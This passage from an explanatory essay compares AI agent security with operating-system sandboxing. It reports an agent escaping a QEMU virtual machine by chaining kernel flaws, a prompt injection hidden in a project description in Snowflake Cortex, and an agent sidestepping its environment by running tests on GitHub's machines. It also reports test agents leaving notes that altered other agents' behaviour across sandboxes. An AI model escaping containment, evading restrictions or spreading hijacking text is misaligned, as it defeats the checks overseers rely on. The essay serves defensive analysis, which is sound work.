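| Newest QEMU and network library, with few features, on Debian 12's kernel | Three previously unknown flaws and one known bug | Only for the known bug, and not in Debian 12 | Escape |
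| Firecracker | Kernel flaws | Yes, in the newest Linux source | The host crashed, no escape |

The researcher also counts the first attempt as an escape, expecting the agent would have succeeded with more revision. Trail of Bits concludes that an ordinary virtual machine no longer contains a sufficiently advanced agent, and that people should treat such agents like persistent, well-equipped attackers. Schneier endorses that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

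The experiment used one machine, and the researcher had told the agent to escape. The agent also ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, which gave it some opportunity to cheat, although the researcher could check the finished attack for cheating. The third attempt is still hard to dismiss, because three of the four flaws were unknown until the agent found them. The fourth was in the host's Debian 12 kernel, which lacked a fix already in the newest Linux source.

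Reducing the attack surface helped throughout the test. The agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't reach it, because the virtual machine ran without a display. It also attacked a print server on the host, but AppArmor blocked access to the files it needed. The agent didn't break out of Firecracker, which simulates few devices, in the time the researcher allowed.

The drop in an attacker's costs is more worrying. Google had paid $250,000 to the discoverer of Januscape, the kernel flaw in the first attempt. The flaw was public but no attack program was available, and the agent took about an hour to build one that nearly worked. That hour isn't equivalent to the discoverer's work, because finding a flaw is harder than exploiting a published one. But in the third attempt the agent also found new flaws, in runs of about 12 hours. The third setup still forced it to combine four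 flaws, but each cost far less than it would have if a person had done the work.

### Needs that depend on the task

A program's needs are mostly fixed when its developer releases it, while an agent's needs depend on what the user asks for. Even the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the rest of the conversation. Systrace generated policies by recording the system calls a program made, but recording is less useful for agents because their past tasks are a poor guide to future ones.

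The rules therefore take more work, but they can be tighter. QEMU's allowlist had to cover every feature that any user might want for as long as the guest ran. An allowlist for one refund can allow only one recipient and one amount, and expire a few minutes later. Models have written rules like this for individual tasks, though with some mistakes.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* avoids part of the difficulty by comparing the model with a user rather than a program. Tools then correspond to system calls, skills to programs, and the software around the model to the kernel. This match is better in that people also want different things each day, and strangers can trick them by email.

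However, operating systems have usually given users broad rights, which is why the borrowed backup program was dangerous. Treating the agent as a user explains why its needs are so hard to list, but a user account's ordinary permissions would give it far more access than most tasks require.

### Open-ended commands and requests

Almost every attempt to read stored data on a Unix system goes through the system call `read`, but an agent can read a file with `cat`, `grep`, `sed` or a program it writes itself. Each command also accepts a wide range of inputs, some of which can start other commands.

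Snowflake's Cortex, an agent for working with company data, had a list of commands it could run without approval, including `cat`. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in a project's description could make the agent run malicious code inside a command that began with `cat`. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison, writing about the case in March 2026, called such lists "inherently unreliable". He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to limit the process from outside. This approach works for files because every command needs system calls to reach them.

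Web requests have no such fixed layer, because each site decides what a request does. Willison described a case in October in which ChatGPT's web page accepted scripts from only a handful of sites, including YouTube. Researchers found a YouTube service that would return a script they chose. Combined with other flaws, this let them take over accounts. OpenAI fixed the problem.

Even when a site works as expected, permission to contact it may be too broad. CoSAI, a coalition of companies working on AI security, gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which part of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. A sandbox controls only the first. To control the second, CoSAI wants each permission to specify the person, the action, the resource and the conditions.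 If one agent hands work to another, the recipient should never get wider rights than the first agent has.

Some newer sandboxes protect secret keys without evaluating commands. Deno Sandbox, which Willison reviewed in February 2026, gives the confined code a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real key when a request goes to the approved site. The code never receives the key, so it can't leak it, but it can still misuse the key at that site.

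### Agents that look for another way

A confined program normally misuses an excess permission only after an attacker takes it over. Until then, the permission does no harm and may stay on the allowlist unnoticed for years. An agent may find and use such a permission during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

Willison gives a harmless example from 2026. He asked Claude Fable 5 to test a tool that starts small virtual machines, but the agent's environment could not run them. The agent noticed that GitHub's test machines could, and it had access to a project on GitHub. It added temporary instructions to the project, ran the tests on GitHub's machines, collected the results and removed the instructions. Willison was pleased, but if somebody had been relying on the environment to keep the agent away from virtual machines, the restriction would have failed without any bug. The agents in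 OpenAI's July incident showed the same persistence, with much worse results.

A more capable agent makes such a search more dangerous. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run. Safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and the models had some extra starting access.

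Security specialists disagree about how much the models' capability explains the 2026 incidents. Thomas Ptacek, in a comment that Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 with the right software around it could have escaped and broken into most networks. He thinks the OpenAI case is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe argues that basic practices, including better sandboxing, would have stopped the incidents. He limits this claim to models as capable as those of today "or maybe three months ago".

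The Trail of Bits test partly supports Saxe, since basic practices evidently helped but were not enough on the test machine. Installing updates promptly would have removed the flaw used in the first attempt, and Firecracker withstood the agent when QEMU did not. But the researcher followed much of the usual advice before the third attempt, and the agent still got out.

### Refusals that an agent can read

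When glibc received an unexpected error from `clone3`, programs couldn't start threads, and a person had to work out why. An agent can read an explanation of why it was refused and try something else. Even on long tasks, Sapien's agents got past most refusals within one retry. A mistake in an agent's allowlist should therefore cause less breakage than one in a system-call filter, so the owner has less reason to switch the allowlist off.

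The same ability helps an agent that an attacker has misled, because an explanation also shows what the next attempt has to satisfy. Whether that matters depends on the rule. Sapien's refund rule permits so few payments that the explanation reveals little that would help the attacker. But if a rule blocks only one of several commands that do the same thing, the agent will soon find another.

Refusals can also do harm. Garfinkel found that they could leave a program with administrator rights it had tried to give up. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. Willison recounts that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier blocked the command after having allowed the program to start.

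### Instructions that travel between sandboxes

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked in September 2026 whether sandboxing is enough to contain rogue agents. He presents himself as judging other people's arguments, and his most distinctive point is about what passes between sandboxes. He starts with OpenAI's test agents, which ran in separate sandboxes but left notes for one another in the shared package store. The notes changed what the recipients did.

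Green calls this "the two halves of a worm": text that hijacks an agent, and an agent that carries the text to the next one. He argues that personal agents would supply the same ingredients if email, Slack or shared documents replaced the package store. OpenAI's researchers have published evidence that models will pass on such text, though Green notes that nobody has yet seen it spread outside tests.

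The comparison with programs is weakest when agents exchange messages. Harmful instructions could spread from one agent to another even if each agent stayed inside its sandbox and sent only messages that its allowlist permits. Worms have long spread between separate computers, but they usually needed a bug in the receiving program or a person who opened the wrong file. Harmful instructions could spread between agents without either, because an agent has to read messages and act on some of them to be useful.

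Processors can defend against a similar problem by marking parts of memory as data and blocking the execution of anything stored there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* finds no dependable equivalent for language models, which receive instructions and data as one stream of text. It recommends labelling text by its origin and checking tool calls outside the model, as FORGE does.

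### What carries over from operating systems

Sandboxes transferred well to agents in the paper's tests, which ran 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents with the settings a typical user would have. Every attack succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. The other three agents' sandboxes stopped 13 of 15 attempts to reach protected files, settings and passwords. Small mistakes caused the two failures.

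Isolation between users and between skills was much worse. Eleven of the 13 such attacks that applied to those three agents succeeded. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, the text that the model works from, and all four revealed one user's secret to another. An operating system prevents the equivalent leak between processes by giving each one its own memory. The researchers think an agent could similarly give each tool only the text it needs, but none of the four did.

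The researchers conclude that sandboxes and network filters can transfer to agents largely unchanged, that isolation and permissions need adapting, and that some abilities of agents remain insecure by design. Combining the protections that the four products already had would improve security without new research. The tests support this for direct attacks, the only kind the researchers tried.

Unlike a program, a model may also decline to take part in an attack. The main tests used Qwen3.5, a freely available model. When the researchers repeated the 16 attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, without adapting them, only five worked. On IronClaw, where they adapted some prompts, GPT-5.5 stopped just one of the seven attacks that had succeeded before. The model's refusals reduced the damage on OpenClaw, but an attacker who can rewrite a prompt may get past them.

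### Discovery and repair

AI could offset easier attacks if it sped up repairs as much. No study from 2026 seems to have measured both effects on the same set of flaws, but several cases show where repairs are delayed.

On 19 August 2026, security researchers at Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Two days later, they had confirmed that an attacker could run code on sites built with Drupal or WordPress without logging in. They reported it on 24 August. The next entry in the timeline Willison quotes is PHP's acknowledgement on 21 September, four weeks later. By 21 October, attack programs were circulating more widely, helped by copies of a video that its makers had deleted. These dates don't show how long the fix took, but finding the flaw was evidently much faster than the human exchange that followed.

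Trail of Bits lists eight flaws that its agent found in the third attempt. When the company published its account, four still had no fix. For at least two of the others, a fix existed but Debian 12 had not yet included it, in one case partly because nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem. A capable model can read a public fix and work out what it repaired, so a delay that once carried little risk can now expose users.

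Repairs have sped up most where one organisation controls both the code and the updates, as Mozilla does with Firefox. Most sandboxes for agents combine components from several projects, which is how Arrakis came to lag behind Cloud Hypervisor, one of its components. Using AI to write fixes faster does not remove this delay.

Defenders also have trouble using the best models. Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* quotes Hugging Face's account of investigating the July break-in. The company submitted the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run itself. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* reports that the US government had required limits on American models' cybersecurity abilities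 as a condition of release. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort.

People can delay a repair even after software has found the fault. In *ai safety vs security*, Alderson quotes Anthropic's admission that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, which left flawed training environments in use for longer. Similarly, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June but let the test continue.

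AI may help more with repairing the allowlist than with repairing the code that enforces it. Docker's users waited months for a fix to the `clone3` failures, while Sapien writes new rules for each task within minutes. Nobody has to distribute those rules to millions of computers, and a mistake in them lasts only as long as the task. Bugs in the kernel, the proxy or the virtual machine still require a software update, which takes longer, and every agent that relies on that software remains exposed until the update arrives.
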